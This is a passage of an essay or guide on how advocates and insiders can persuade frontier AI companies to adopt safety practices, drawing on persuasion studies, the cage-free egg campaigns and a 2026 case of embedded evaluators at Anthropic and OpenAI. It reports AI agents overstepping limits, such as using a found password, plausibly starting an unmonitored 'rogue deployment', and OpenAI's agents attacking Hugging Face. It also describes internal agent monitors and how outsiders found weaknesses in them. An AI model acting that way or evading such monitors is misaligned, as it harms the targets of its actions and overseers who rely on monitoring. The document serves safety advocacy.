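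These are rare measurements of something like ΔP, the extra chance of adoption that a request brings. Attending the talk raised the chance of adoption by 0.10, and being invited raised it by about 0.04, since fewer than four in ten of those invited came. The earlier ranking example used an invented ΔP of 0.3 for two of its practices. That looks optimistic by comparison, although a memo about a pending decision is more targeted than a talk to a large group of mayors.

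In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. They gave up more for results from larger studies, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. On average, they moved their beliefs towards the findings, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

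Hjort and colleagues point out that reminder letters are simple and cheap, and that the talk took place at a convention run by an organisation the mayors trusted. A plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the information appeared to have more effect in municipalities that were already sending a communication to taxpayers, though they could not rule out another explanation. Like a mayor, a chief executive has a good deal of personal power over policy. But AI executives hear about safety constantly, so general research is unlikely to be news to them, though six cases from their own companies' logs might be.

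### Moral arguments and business arguments

In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues studied employees who had tried to get managers to act on social issues. They surveyed 141 working adults, 88 pairs of employees and managers, and another 305 pairs, and ran an experiment with 170 adults (American Psychological Association, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality*, 2019).

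In the surveys, moral arguments were most successful when employees tied them to the organisation's own values or mission. Economic arguments and moral arguments without that link were less successful. Mayer and colleagues found support for the explanation that managers expected to feel guilty if they refused.

In the experiment, participants imagined supervising a factory and rated an employee who proposed a green technology. Contrary to the surveys, they found the business case more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suspects that they answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That is possible, but the surveys have a weakness too. Employees may choose moral language when they already know that their manager shares their values, in which case those values would explain its success. The experiment largely avoids this problem, so the case for moral language is weaker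 than the study's headline suggests.

AI companies publish missions and safety frameworks, and an adviser can cite the values in them. The specimen relies mainly on evidence and cost, and adds one sentence about what the company promised in its framework. At a company where few people care about catastrophic risk, that sentence will probably be less persuasive than the password in the log file.

### Four objections

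OpenAI and Anthropic both say they monitor their internal agents. If their accounts are accurate, decision makers who object that rivals will not do this are wrong. When the objection is true of another practice, the reply depends on who benefits. A company that contains its own agents protects itself whatever its rivals do. If a safeguard would mostly send dangerous customers to a competitor, the adviser should admit that and suggest that the company promise to adopt it if its rivals make the same promise.

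A research lead who complains that "it slows us down" is usually right, and the adviser should answer with an estimate of how much. Suppose the team waiting for the new permission in the specimen is a tenth of the company. A week's delay for that team equals 0.7 days for the whole company, and a year of the monitor's computing adds about 0.9 days. If an incident would stop all work for two weeks, the monitor saves time overall only if it cuts the yearly chance of such an incident by about 12 percentage points. At full coverage, it would have to cut that chance by about 31 points, which hardly any research lead would believe it could. So the adviser has to justify full monitoring by the harm it prevents rather than the delays it avoids.

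Monitoring can also make it possible to use a model. OpenAI restored staff access to its long-running model only after adding monitoring and giving users more visibility and control. A research lead might offer a compromise, such as a simple filter that checks each action separately. The adviser should explain that this filter would miss the outcome a whole sequence of actions is leading to. OpenAI argues that reviewers must consider that outcome as well as whether each action is allowed.

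The objection that "the risk is speculative" is partly true, because nobody has seen an AI agent cause a catastrophe from inside a company. Some of the steps towards one are less speculative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its early 2026 assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged that these agents could plausibly have begun a minimal "rogue deployment", in which some of them would keep working without anyone knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. Anyone who cites this should keep the words "plausibly" and "minimal", because METR was judging what the agents could have started.

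A sceptical manager may also give weight to a competitor's reasons for spending money. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the growing risk of developing and testing capable models internally as a reason to strengthen the company's safeguards.

The company's own logs are better evidence than either. If nobody has read any of them, the adviser can first ask reviewers to read a sample of 400 sessions. If the reviewers find nothing, the adviser should say that the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent (three divided by 400), or 375 sessions a week at the specimen company, but also admit that the case for monitoring has become weaker.

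Lawyers who say "it creates legal exposure" have several real concerns: a published promise can be enforceable, a plaintiff may demand the logs, and a monitor may uncover an incident that the company then has to report. The company can address the first by running the practice as an internal pilot and deciding later whether to add it to its published framework. For the second, the lawyers can settle how long the company keeps the logs and who may read them before the pilot starts, because changing those rules after an incident would look far worse.

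A company can't remove its duty to report, and not looking is a poor way to avoid it because the victim may notice first. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Depending on the case, a court might be harder on a company that kept records of a problem or on one that never checked, so an adviser shouldn't promise that monitoring lowers the legal risk. It is better to ask the lawyers to compare the legal risk with and without the practice, since they will otherwise tend to assess only the risk it adds.

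### What goes wrong

If an adviser sends a manager all twelve practices they have ranked, the manager can approve the two easiest and feel that they have responded. The manager also gets requests from other people. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the Brazilian experiments, warns that local leaders face information overload when many motivated people try to persuade them. Safety advocates can reduce the overload on managers by agreeing on one request for each decision and holding the rest back.

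The smallest claim about risk that justifies the decision is usually the safest. An eight-week trial, for example, needs only evidence that agents sometimes go outside their tasks unnoticed. Writers may be tempted to overstate the risk because a modest claim can seem too weak to get attention. In the specimen memo, two agents used a password they had found. If the memo had called this an attack on the company, an engineer who knew the two cases would have corrected it in the meeting, and the head of research would have doubted the other figures too.

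Managers also approve work that nobody then does. The sentence "The company will monitor its agents" doesn't assign the work to anyone, so the teams that build agents, run the computers and handle security can each assume that another team is doing it. A named owner may also leave. In the American trials, cities kept the tested version 33 percent of the time when their contact for the trial still worked there, and 19 percent when that person had left. The difference is modest and may have other causes, but a proposal can name a stand-in in one line.

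A manager who receives the memo after making the decision has to admit a mistake as well as approve a practice. If the head of research had already given the agents permission to change training code, the adviser could ask for a date to review that permission and have the sample of sessions ready by then. Some late requests can still succeed, for example if the company has just found a fault and is looking for a fix. Otherwise it is usually better to find out when the next similar decision is due.

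### Tailoring a message honestly

The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* summarises advice from Susan Ashford, who worked on the issue-selling studies, and her co-author James Detert. They recommend tailoring the pitch to the audience's goals, values and knowledge, after learning what these are. They also suggest presenting an idea as a positive opportunity, "not a response to a threat".

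An adviser can honestly give the research lead the computing figures first and the lawyer the rules on logs. The advice about threats suits safety practices less well, because many of them exist only to prevent a disaster. Concealing the main reason for a practice makes it less likely to last. For example, an adviser could probably get agent monitoring approved as a debugging tool, but the company would switch it off when a better debugging tool came along, without anyone in charge knowing that it was also there to catch sabotage.

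A practical safeguard is to send everyone the same page, with the same facts, probabilities and main reason, and vary only the covering note. If the adviser would be embarrassed for two readers to compare covering notes, at least one needs rewriting.

Leaving out awkward evidence is harder for a reader to detect. Someone asking for filters on biology questions should mention that Active Site's trial found that language models gave novices no clear benefit, and explain why they want the filters anyway. The commentary on the Brazilian experiments also warns about motivated people who supply selective evidence, and this warning applies to safety advocates. Advocates should tell the company who funds them and what they plan to ask for next, which is why the specimen mentions full coverage before the head of research agrees to the trial.

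Advisers should also be careful about appealing to guilt, which may be part of what makes moral arguments work. They can fairly remind a manager of a promise the company has made. But if they put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, they should not tell the manager that people will die if the company rejects the recommendation.

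## Choosing between inside advocacy, collaboration and public pressure

The writer of the specimen memo runs agent infrastructure and can get a page to the head of research. Few people who want an AI company to change have such access, and those who do may still get no answer. Andreas Kirsch's internal complaint about Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism changed nothing, by his account, but Google made some concessions within two weeks after he made the clause public.

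Publicity probably worked there because the request was simple. Anyone could read the clause and see what was wrong with it, and Google could respond with a message to staff. Someone who wants better isolation of test environments can't show the problem in one screenshot. The best route therefore depends on the request as well as on who makes it.

### Who can use which route

*15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) lists ways to affect what a developer does, from joining it to suing or insuring it. Wehner thought about the question for one day and did not analyse how well each option works, so the list is mainly useful for finding overlooked options. The table covers those most relevant to a specific safety request.

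| Route | Who can use it | Main cost to them | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff inside the company | Employees, ideally near the decision | Political capital, sometimes the job | Google let a Pentagon AI contract lapse after staff protests in 2018; Kirsch's disclosure got nowhere |
| Job candidates | People with an offer they might refuse | An awkward conversation | Anecdotes of small concessions |
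| A tool or text the company can use | Researchers, engineers, policy writers | Months of work that the company may ignore | Companies took up METR's outline for scaling policies |
| Investors and customers | Large funders, big business customers, governments | A great deal of money, or a worse deal | Investors have changed how OpenAI is run; little record on specific practices |
| Public scorecards | Research and advocacy groups | Staff to keep the scores accurate | Companies sometimes improve afterwards, for several possible reasons |
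| Open letters and protest | Anyone, though insiders get more attention | Time; for insiders, their careers | Better for narrow requests than for a pause |
| Lawmakers | Advocates, voters, companies themselves | Years, and compromise | State laws now bind every large developer, mostly to mild duties |

Staff have the best information and the fewest people between them and decision makers, but there aren't many of them. Wehner put the combined workforce of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at 6,600 in 2025. He thinks employees who push for change have more leverage when outsiders are pushing too.

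A candidate with a job offer has a brief advantage until they accept, because the company wants to hire them. They can say that they are keen to join and that one change would make the decision easier, such as a written rule on which outside researchers safety staff may talk to. If they decline the job, they can tell the recruiter why, since recruiters have to explain why candidates turn down offers. One candidate will rarely change a policy this way, but ten who give the same reason in the same quarter might, especially if their skills are scarce.

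Outside researchers can do some of the company's work for it. Wehner advises anyone who builds a tool to put significant effort into getting it used, because even a good monitoring method can't protect anyone if no company knows about it. Karnofsky says in the 80,000 Hours interview that, inside Anthropic, he can try an idea, discover a hundred ways it breaks or gets in people's way, and fix them. Outside researchers lack this advantage, so they need at least one engineer at the company who will try an early version and report what went wrong.

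Investors can have a large effect if they have enough money. Wehner gives the example of SoftBank, which made an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's governance, after which OpenAI tried to restructure. Open Philanthropy had earlier gained the right to nominate a director of OpenAI through a $30 million grant. That right turned out to be worth less than it had seemed. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days because it didn't have the loyalty of the staff or the other investors.

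Small shareholders have less influence. They can file resolutions at Alphabet and Meta, but the founders of both companies control most of the votes. Consumer boycotts are common in animal and environmental campaigns, but Wehner finds that people concerned with AI safety have used them much less. A government that buys AI for its armed forces could set security conditions in the contract, which is probably the strongest form of customer pressure.

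### How campaigners won the cage-free pledges

Karnofsky's model for public pressure is the campaign against battery cages, in which egg-laying hens spend their lives without room to flap their wings. He helped fund the campaign and regards it as Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

Between early 2015 and about the end of 2016, over 200 American companies, including the 25 largest grocers, promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70 percent of the country's non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5 percent. Most of the money for the campaigns came from $3 million in grants to four groups.

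The friendly side of the work began long before. Over a decade, advocates got to know decision makers at large food companies and learned who inside each company favoured reform. Every year they held multi-day sessions to help food buyers plan the change. They used shareholder proposals to thank companies for earlier reforms, and they bought advertisements in trade magazines such as *Supermarket News* to praise new policies where competitors would see them.

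When a company refused, the advocates prepared a campaign and tried to meet the company to show it the plan before launching. In many cases the company then made the pledge. If it didn't, they protested outside its shops, posted videos of hens at its suppliers, advertised around its headquarters and asked film stars to write to it. The videos worked especially well against companies whose marketing had shown much nicer conditions, because customers felt deceived.

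Several things made the threat credible, and someone approaching an AI company could copy them. Most of the major groups had agreed for the first time to make the same demand. Until then, companies had faced different demands from several groups and could satisfy none of them. The groups also worked through one sector at a time, so each company could see competitors that had already agreed. After McDonald's made its pledge in September 2015, Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months. Some fast food chains had earlier pledged to make just 2 to 5 percent of their eggs cage-free, which led egg producers to build some of the capacity needed for the larger pledges.

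Concentration in the grocery industry also helped, because persuading one large grocer affected a great many hens. *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), reports that the four largest American grocers increased their market share from 13 to 33 percent after 1990.

It is harder to say how much of this the campaigns caused. Open Philanthropy is confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates, but concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first companies signed, which was before its grants. The campaigns also built on 15 years of undercover investigations and on a California law that required more space for hens from January 2015. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in pledges doesn't prove that outreach caused it, because American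 states and the European Union were restricting cages in the same period.

### How many of the pledges companies kept

Karnofsky estimated that companies kept "like 50%, maybe more" of their pledges, while the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, reported 92 percent. Both figures come from mid-2025, and they can both be right because they count different pledges.

| Share fulfilled | Which pledges | As of |
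|---|---|---|
| 92% | Those due in 2024 or earlier, from 1,147 companies | July 2025 |
| About 52% | All of them, due or not: over 1,400 of over 2,700 companies | June 2025 |
| 16% | The 1,116 due by the end of 2025 | September 2025 |

The middle row comes from *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025), which the interview links to Karnofsky's remark. The article counts every company that has promised to go cage-free, including those with years left to do it. Bollard ran the grants programme that funded the campaigns, so he had reason to present the results favourably, though he is blunt about the companies that broke their promises.

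The 92 percent fulfillment rate for cage-free egg pledges covers only those with deadlines of 2024 or earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* gives the number of companies.

The bottom row comes from Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*. More than 40 percent of all cage-free policies had a 2025 deadline. With less than four months left, companies had fulfilled 175 of those pledges and were reporting progress on another 298. They were not reporting progress on the remaining 643, so outsiders could not tell how those were going.

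Companies had fulfilled about 1,055 (92 percent) of the 1,147 pledges due by the end of 2024. Adding those due in 2025 brings the total to roughly 1,230 of 2,263, or 54 percent. If companies then completed every pledge on which they were reporting progress, the share would reach 68 percent. This estimate is rough because one source counts companies and the other counts commitments, and a company can make several. Still, it is close to Karnofsky's figure, and it suggests that companies with early deadlines found the change easiest.

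These percentages ignore company size, so a small restaurant chain that keeps its promise counts as much as Walmart, which didn't. If every American company had kept its pledge, more than 70 percent of the country's hens would now live outside cages. The figure in March 2026 was 47.7 percent, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026). That is still a large rise from about 13 percent a decade earlier.

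The grocers account for most of the shortfall. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) describes the case of Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop. The company had promised to finish switching to cage-free eggs by the end of 2025, then postponed the date to 2032. Several groups campaigned against the company for a year, with protests at its headquarters near Amsterdam and Super Bowl advertisements in New England. Mercy For Animals' *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition* also reports a petition from more than 6,000 consumers.

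In March 2026 the company agreed to report its progress every year and set goals of 75 percent for 2026 and 85 percent for 2028. It kept the 2032 date. Some of the country's largest animal groups had worked for a year to get this timetable for a promise the company had already made once.

Laws had a more immediate effect on the grocers that were behind on their pledges. Target had blamed high prices for missing its pledge. Bollard and Buckland found that it charged $4.69 for a dozen cage-free eggs in Chicago, $1.70 more than for its cheapest caged eggs. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, it sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as its cheapest caged eggs in Chicago.

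Laws can also be delayed. Open Philanthropy reported in 2019 that Arizona had delayed its ban by seven years and that Michigan's egg producers had lobbied to delay a ban they had earlier supported. The same post cited research on earlier corporate pledges, which suggested that just under half of companies making new animal welfare pledges would keep them.

For an AI practice, 50 percent is therefore a more cautious starting value than 92 percent for K, the chance that an adopted practice lasts. An adviser could raise K for a practice that a company can complete once, such as releasing people from a contract clause, and should lower it for one that the company has to pay for every month.

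### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Animal Charity Evaluators lists conditions that make a corporate campaign more likely to work. The list draws partly on theory and expert opinion, and almost all of the evidence behind it concerns chickens in America and Europe. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions and clearly fails others.

| Condition that helps | Eggs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
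| A few large companies dominate | Yes, among grocers | Yes, even more so |
| Companies claim values they can be shown to break | Often | Often; most publish safety frameworks |
| The request is simple and easy to check | A barn has cages or it doesn't | Rarely; most practices are technical and happen out of sight |
| Consumers care, and can switch | To some extent | They can switch, but few choose a chatbot for its internal safeguards |
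| The change is easy to make | 19 cents more per dozen to produce | Varies from almost nothing to a large share of research |
| The product has no strategic value to the state | Mostly true | False |

The last row may matter most. An AI company under pressure can argue to its government that a costly precaution would help China, while a grocer under pressure over cages has no such national security argument. Officials who agree with the AI company may protect it from regulation or even ask it to move faster.

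Having few companies also has a drawback. A grocer that gives up cages helps the hens in its own supply chain even if no other grocer does the same. With some AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons, one company's refusal can undo much of what the others have done. Egg campaigners could also start with willing companies and use dozens of early pledges to isolate the rest. There are too few frontier developers for that approach, although two or three leading companies might be enough to make a practice look normal.

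Karnofsky accepts that the analogy is imperfect. He expects AI companies to be better prepared to ignore protesters than food companies were, and he thinks more of the work is deciding what to ask for and making it practical. Once a safeguard is cheap, he suggests mild complaint may be enough, because companies already compete for talent by claiming to care about safety. Where that isn't enough, he would have the press report which companies do what. Employees would read the coverage and think differently about their employer, and the company would find it harder to recruit.

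Wiblin raised xAI as a counterexample. Its chatbot Grok had recently begun to call itself Hitler, and despite wide press coverage the company kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI still had a safety policy and took some precautions, and that some food companies are also worse than others. This is a fair defence of partial progress, but in making it he concedes that publicity has little influence on a company whose staff don't mind bad press.

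### Scorecards

Several groups have tried to supply the comparison that Karnofsky wants. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman scored companies against the actions he thought they should take. In effect, all three asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities, publish what they would do about the results and let outsiders check.

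The grades have been poor. In July 2025 the institute's highest grade was Anthropic's C+, and SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than weak. Anthropic got a C+ again in the institute's next edition, in December.

xAI, which had done badly in both rankings, published a finished safety framework in August 2025, between the two editions of the scorecards. The scorecards may have added some embarrassment, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and had already missed its own deadline for completing the draft, and European rules that called for a similar document were taking effect that month. Showing that the scorecards had a larger effect would require evidence from inside the company, such as an account from a staff member who saw the grade come up in a discussion of the framework.

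An overall grade is also easy to dismiss because it combines dozens of judgments, and a company can dispute the weights or point to the category where it did well. The egg campaigners' trackers mostly show one number, the share of a company's eggs that are cage-free, and Sarfas reports that 25 global companies published that figure for the first time in 2024. An AI scorecard could also track a single practice, such as the share of internal agent activity that each company monitors or the number of working days that outside testers get with a new model, and leave a blank for any company that won't disclose its figure.

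A scorecard can do harm if companies lose marks for what they admit. Anthropic's published risk reports gave METR, and everyone who read METR's reviews, a lot to criticise, while a developer that publishes nothing gives critics much less to work with. A scorer who wants more disclosure should give the lowest mark where a company discloses nothing, and penalise a fault less if the company found and reported it than if outsiders exposed it.

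### Open letters

The most famous open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, also made the largest request. It called on every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and it drew enormous press coverage and may have made governments more willing to act, but no leading company announced a pause.

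*A Right to Warn*, the June 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees, made four narrower requests. Companies should stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI backed down on its non-disparagement agreements before the letter came out, after the press reported what departing staff stood to lose. A California law requiring the anonymous channel took effect 19 months after the letter, though legislators had many other influences. Google kept its lifetime clause until Kirsch published it. These cases suggest that the letter helped define what staff should ask for, but the clearest changes in contracts came after someone made a particular document public.

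The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and by November Anthropic's chief executive had given his proposals for legislation almost the same title as the letter. The attack and early evidence of how good Astra was at hacking are enough to explain the pause without the letter, though a supporter could easily present it as the letter's success. The similar title is also weak evidence of influence, because adopting a phrase is much easier than changing a release date. The letter may still have helped executives to say in public what some of them already thought.

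An organiser can make a letter's effect easier to judge by asking each company for one action by a stated date, and by recording beforehand what the company already planned to do. If the companies that got the request then take the action and similar ones that didn't get it do not, the letter is more likely to have been the cause, though with so few companies the evidence would still be weak.

### Silence, false credit and closed doors

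People who work with AI companies and people who campaign against them often distrust each other. Campaigners worry about safety-washing, in which a company uses its links with respected safety researchers to look more careful than it is. Wehner recommends collaboration but acknowledges the problem. A collaborator may have to choose between speaking honestly and staying on good terms with the company. He is also sceptical of the Frontier Model Forum, because the companies finance and lead it, and he thinks that industry standards can head off stronger rules.

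The egg campaign shows how cooperating with an industry can silence its critics. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States made a deal with the egg producers' trade association. The producers would stop defending battery cages, and both sides would ask Congress to require larger ones. Advocates stopped their ballot campaigns against cages. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the law, Congress refused to pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. The largest wave of pledges began within a year. Other causes contributed to the timing, but the advocates had given up one of their strongest tools for three years and got no law in return.

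The evidence on false credit is more reassuring. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that welfare reforms have had a negligible or slightly positive effect on public attitudes to animals, so people don't seem to conclude that the problem has gone away. It still warns that good publicity for the industry could cancel the gains in the long run. For AI, the main worry is probably legislators, who may accept a company's voluntary measures as a reason not to regulate it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

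Researchers who collaborate with a company can protect themselves by agreeing terms before they start. They can ask for the right to publish criticism, with only confidential details removed, and the right to tell the public if the work ends early. The company should also agree not to cite the collaboration as evidence of safety without linking to the findings. If it rejects all of these terms, it may want the partnership mainly for its reputation.

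Pressure can also do harm, mostly to insiders. After reading a hostile article, a manager may stop returning calls or suspect colleagues of supplying the details. OpenAI staff have had reason to fear such suspicion since the company's October dismissals. Companies can also respond to pressure by saying less publicly. As their 2025 deadlines approached, Albertsons and Marriott removed their promises to reach 100 percent cage-free eggs, and Subway hadn't given an update in years.

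Dividing the work reduces both dangers. Anyone who depends on a company for access to its models should publish findings and leave the campaigning to others. Campaigners should rely on public documents, so that nobody inside the company comes under suspicion. Both should ask for the same practice in the same words. The egg groups gained a good deal from that kind of agreement, and the only drawback is that each group has to give up its own list.

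### A rule for choosing

An adviser can sort companies by how they responded the last time someone asked for a safety measure or criticised them for lacking one.

| How the company behaves | Start with | If it refuses or stalls |
|---|---|---|
| It recruits people by its reputation for safety and answers criticism in detail | A private request from staff or a researcher, with the practice already worked out | Candidates who ask about it; a public comparison with a rival that does more |
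| It protects a large brand but rarely acts on safety unprompted | A meeting that sets out the request, a date and what will follow | Press coverage of one checkable failing; requests from large customers |
| It ignores bad publicity, and its staff don't seem to mind | Lawmakers and government buyers | Quiet help for the few insiders who care, with measures that need nobody's permission |

In recent years Anthropic has mostly behaved like the company in the top row. It has promised to try to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost, so public comparisons are more useful with Anthropic than with other companies. Google's response to Kirsch fits the middle row. Wiblin's account of xAI in 2025 fits the bottom row, though the company may have changed since.

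The same company can belong in different rows for different requests. A company that would expand its monitoring after a polite memo may refuse even to discuss a six-month pause. If a practice would put the company well behind its competitors, the adviser should go to lawmakers from the start, or ask the company for a promise that takes effect once named rivals have made it too. The egg companies gave way over a change that adds about 1.6 cents to the cost of producing an egg. Nothing in their case suggests that protest alone would have won a change costing them a tenth of their business.

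In every row, the private request should come first, because it takes little effort and leaves the public routes open. A company that first hears of a request in the newspaper may treat the people behind it as opponents from then on. The private request needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a contract clause and three months for a change to how the company runs its agents. Before the first meeting, the adviser should decide what will happen if the deadline passes, and then tell the company. It is better not to make a threat that the adviser isn't willing to carry out.

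## A worked case: outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements to let them in. Before that, evaluators had negotiated privately and run small trials with both companies. Researchers had also written open letters, and each company had watched what the other did.

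### The trials that came first

METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, began with little bargaining power. Its early post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that several companies had given it some non-public access and free computing for informal tests before release. METR wanted formal commitments from these companies, but none had made one.

By 2026 companies were showing outsiders more. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That spring, according to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In its June progress report, METR argued that outsiders could assess a whole company at regular intervals, and that this was much more promising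 than assessing one model at release.

OpenAI ran a similar trial from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The researchers said they expected more openness in future.

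The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was even shorter. Its three researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

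Together, the trials gave both companies some evidence that outsiders could enter sensitive systems and find faults that staff had missed. They also gave evaluators two clear requests to make next, for more time and for more control over what they published.

### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. His first step was to embed evaluators at Anthropic. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

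Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, it also said that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or look it up, while an assessor with an agreed scope can look only at what the company accepted beforehand. The second statement therefore already allowed for much less than the first seemed to offer.

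"Employee-like access" also doesn't specify how many people will have it, to which systems, for how long or from what date, so two careful readers could have disagreed about whether almost any arrangement kept the promise. Anyone who wanted more from OpenAI would have done well to send it a one-page definition of the phrase that week, while Altman was getting credit for the pledge.

### Accenture and the meaning of independence

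On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. It also wrote that embedded evaluators could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which most earlier outside testing had not tried to do.

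On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

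Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The letter rules this out only if the payment depends on the results, although an evaluator that hopes for a renewed contract may still feel some pressure. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI. To judge whether Accenture is independent, an outsider would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. Anthropic accepts that paying evaluators itself is a stopgap, and wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

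METR avoids the payment problem. It takes no compensation for risk assessments, though it accepts free access and computing from the companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to pay its own staff at Anthropic. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which answers the criticism about money but not about personal ties.

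### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

The contracts remained unsettled despite the promises of editorial freedom. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

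Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it left control of methods and conclusions to evaluators it already knew, and kept a right of approval only with new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. It is also hard to keep trade secrets out of safety work, because the same details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and may explain why the model misbehaves.

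METR published its own terms on 14 October. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a proposal for assessing alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, it also said outside researchers should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

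The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it when the assessment really needs it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

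METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Few other evaluators have these rights. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

- In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need approval to publish. SecureBio is there, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
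- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can criticise in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access. In October METR was the only evaluator in it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Accenture was therefore not yet in the top tier, although Anthropic had presented Accenture's involvement a month earlier as a step towards employee-like access. Letting new evaluators earn a higher tier is a reasonable response to the fear of leaks, but Anthropic decides which ones move up.

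Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating when it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been closely involved in its work with outside evaluators.

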